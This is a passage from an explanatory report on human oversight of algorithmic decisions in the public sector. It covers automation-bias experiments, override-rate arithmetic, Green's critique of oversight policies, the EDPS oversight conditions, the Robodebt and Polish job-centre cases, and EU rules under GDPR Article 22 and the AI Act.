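The clearest distinction in the evidence is between wanting reasons and wanting a person to give them. Hearings and explanations can make a decision seem much fairer even when a machine provides them, and there is much less evidence that a human has to. The gap that remained in the German experiment could reflect a wish for human contact. But the human letters were also signed, so people may have valued having somebody to hold responsible.

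Giving reasons is courteous, but it also helps people respond to a decision. An American in the workshops said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The mother who learns that all her chosen centres are full can check whether that is true, contest it or apply elsewhere. What looks like a wish for respectful treatment may therefore partly be a wish for control. Henning and Langenbach's participants could not appeal in any version, so their answers don't show how much each wish contributed.

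There is reasonably good evidence that people care about something besides accuracy. They felt less in control of a system described to them as more efficient, and a human who hardly checked anything was enough to close the fairness gap in court. But answerability and control are very hard to tell apart, because the official who can overrule an algorithm is usually also the one who has to justify the result. It is unfair to blame officials who have lost the power to intervene, so answerability and control tend to disappear together.

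The two can exist separately, however. A minister may have to answer to parliament for an automated tax system without being able to change anyone's bill, while an anonymous clerk may be able to cancel a bill without ever explaining why. An experiment could use similar arrangements to test all four explanations, with an algorithm deciding alone in every version. It would vary four features independently:

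- whether a named official has to justify the decision in public;
- whether someone can reverse the decision within a week;
- whether the algorithm makes mistakes in 1% or 10% of cases;
- whether the applicant explains their situation to a person or a chatbot.

There would be 16 versions, but each comparison could use the whole sample. With 1,600 people and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on each comparison would be about 0.15 points. That is slightly smaller than the gap that remained when the German letters gave individual reasons.

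The same experiment could test whether one safeguard makes another less important. For example, people might care less about being able to reverse a decision if the algorithm is right 99% of the time. The margin of error for this question would be twice as wide, so researchers would need about four times as many people for the same precision.

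## Whether the human's final say is real

In most descriptions of hybrid decisions, an official can change or reject what the algorithm proposes. The official's final say is *nominal* if the rules grant this power, and *effective* only if the official also examines the cases and is free in practice to act on what they show. A school admissions officer who has to clear 1,000 recommendations in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, and may approve nearly all of them without opening a file. Researchers could still truthfully write in a vignette that this officer decides.

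### A thousand cases and twenty overrides

Suppose an algorithm recommends accepting or rejecting each of 1,000 applicants and gets 10% of them wrong. The officer overrides 2% of its recommendations, so there are 100 errors and 20 overrides. Because every decision is a yes or a no, an override either corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a right one:

errors left = 100 − errors corrected + right recommendations spoiled

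| Where the 20 overrides fall | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on errors | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Half on errors | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| At random | 2 | 18 | 116 |
| All on right recommendations | 0 | 20 | 120 |

Even an officer who overrides only wrong recommendations leaves 80 of the 100 errors in place. An officer who overrides cases at random adds more errors than they correct, because nine in ten recommendations were already right. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are correct.

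A low override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm is wrong, because officers may be checking carefully and finding few mistakes. If the algorithm were wrong in 2% of cases, an officer who read every file and corrected every mistake would override it only 2% of the time.

A few overrides can also matter a great deal if they mostly affect the same group of people. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) consider a government that chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, such as lower unemployment, while caseworkers make the final decisions. They prove that the government can choose the wrong algorithm for its goal if it ignores what caseworkers will change, even when caseworkers are allowed to change only a small share of recommendations. In the school example, 20 overrides could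 change the total number of errors by at most 20, but if they all admitted children from one small neighbourhood, they could greatly improve the chances of admission for children there.

### Do people follow an algorithm too readily?

*Automation bias* is deferring to an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and healthcare. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in public sector decisions with three survey experiments in the Netherlands.

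Participants imagined they were on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted. Participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go counted as following the score. In the second and third experiments, that teacher was randomly given either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. This tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

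The first two samples consisted of members of the public from a commercial panel, which is reasonable because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. The third consisted of civil servants from a government-owned panel, with a response rate of 41%.

| | Public, February 2020 | Public, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
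| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Dutch name | Not compared | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The comparisons by name include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 members of the public and 1,203 civil servants.

Neither experiment with the public found automation bias. Across the two, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. The 95% interval for that difference runs roughly from 2 percentage points in the consultants' favour to 4 in the algorithm's, which rules out a large bias towards the algorithm in this task but not a small one. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants (p = 0.006).

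Participants didn't trust either kind of score too much. About 89% of the public and 95% of the civil servants who saw an algorithm's score chose not to follow it. These override rates are far above 2% largely because of the task. Every participant faced an obvious conflict, set out in one small table, and had only one decision to make. An official with a thousand files may have to search for contrary evidence, and most recommendations won't need changing. The experiments show that people will use their final say when they can see a reason to, but not that they will look for a reason themselves.

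Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that officials may defer more after years of using a system that usually performs well, an effect that cannot be tested with a single decision.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The 3.7-point gap among the public is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it appears. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the gap's direction, but it is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, or 0.083 on the usual two-sided test).

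Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2% followed a low score for a teacher with a Dutch name and 12.9% for one with a Moroccan name. When the score came from an algorithm, the shares were 10.6% and 11.6%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so it doesn't show that algorithms reduce prejudice. But these results provide little direct evidence that stereotypes affect how people treat an algorithm's advice.

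The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name (p = 0.020). The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families, many of them of foreign descent, of fraud. Officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag applicants for checks. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm.

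Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. One result supports this: among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. But civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should, especially to a panel with links to the government. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, nobody can tell how much it changed their attitudes.

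Court records give more reason for concern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson on Kentucky, which made risk scores compulsory in pre-trial decisions in 2011. Judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. The reform at first led judges to release more people before trial, but that increase almost disappeared within a few years. The judges' final say was real, since they often acted against the score, but they did not use it equally for everyone. Court records may not show everything a judge knew about a defendant, so prejudice is not the only possible explanation.

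### When people adjust the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' maths results in autumn 2021. Participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time when they could not adjust the prediction and 73% of the time when they could. But letting them adjust it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points, and they corrected large errors less often than small ones. They had no information about the pupils that the algorithm lacked, whereas the Dutch participants had a separate written assessment.

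In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from what they thought was an AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly if they saw it before making up their own minds. An agency could make officials record a view before they see the algorithm's advice, but the algorithm would then save them much less time.

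### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules meant to protect people from bad algorithms can help governments adopt them. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

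An agency can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who rubber-stamps the results. The other policies require more of the official, but they depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green concludes from the research on human oversight that people cannot reliably do this.

By this argument, requiring oversight that does not work is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for the job. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official for not stopping it. The public may blame the official too, since American participants blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm than for deciding alone.

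Public approval could be part of the problem that Green describes. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people saw an algorithm's recommendation as no less fair than a human judge's decision if a judge reviewed it, even when the judge barely checked it. If people respond that way to real systems, a government can make an algorithm more acceptable by adding a cursory review that doesn't improve its decisions.

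Green wants to move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

### What officials need in order to disagree

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, is more hopeful about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It accepts much of Green's diagnosis, including that a human check cannot justify using a defective algorithm. But it attributes the failures to poor working conditions and poor design, which agencies can improve.

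The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four things that overseers need: a way to intervene, the information to judge a recommendation, real freedom to override it, and the intention to protect the people affected. They also need enough time. Spending ten minutes on each of the admissions officer's 1,000 files would take about four weeks instead of one.

Polish job centres lacked these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

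In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and flagged apparent overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many sent them out without a proper review. The EDPS blames policies and targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

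The two cases fit both Green's argument and the EDPS's. They show that nominal oversight can fail badly, but not whether Polish advisers with more time and independent managers would have caught the errors. The Dutch school board experiments give the EDPS some support, because people who had contrary evidence and were completely free to disagree usually did.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. These professionals were not public officials, but Robodebt's targets suggest that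 public employers can create similar pressures.

Giving an official an override button and a longer deadline is easier than making disagreement safe for their career. The EDPS's conditions also work well as a checklist for the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. For example, an agency could plant known errors among real recommendations and count how many its officials catch before the decisions go out.

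### What EU law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented or, most importantly for governments, if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

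The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes. Official guidance on the GDPR is meant to close it by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. That brings the legal test closer to one based on who has the final say in practice.

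The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but Article 22 still applies in its existing form. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position only in October 2026 and had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in welfare, education, policing, migration and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

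These duties come close to the EDPS's conditions, but Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A supervisor who watches a system and can halt it may be enough, even if most results take effect without review. The article also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, which covers the public services above. An amendment in 2026 delayed that date by 16 months. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

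### What respondents know about overrides

None of the main experiments on hybrid decisions appears to have told people how often officials override the algorithm, though another survey may have. In the EU budget study, institutions would adapt the AI's draft "if necessary". The percentages in the UK permit study described the human's share of the decision, not how often the human disagreed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closest with their low-involvement version, in which the decision would "usually" rest on the algorithm alone, but "usually" could mean 60% of cases or 98%.

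People who approve of a hybrid decision are partly imagining what the official does, so their ratings don't show what they would think of an official who overrode the algorithm in 2% of cases.

Learning how rarely officials override the algorithm would not necessarily turn people against the hybrid. Some might conclude that nobody was checking, others that the algorithm was good. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by also stating what the overrides achieve. For example, they could tell two groups that officials change 20 of 1,000 recommendations, but tell one group that 80 errors remain and the other that 116 do. If both groups rated the hybrid similarly, that would suggest people value the official's power to intervene more than how well the official uses it.

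For now, an agency that cites public support for human oversight needs to show that its officials work as the survey described. People in the American experiment found a procedure fairer when an official analysed every case. An agency that promises this but checks only some cases is relying on approval for a different procedure.
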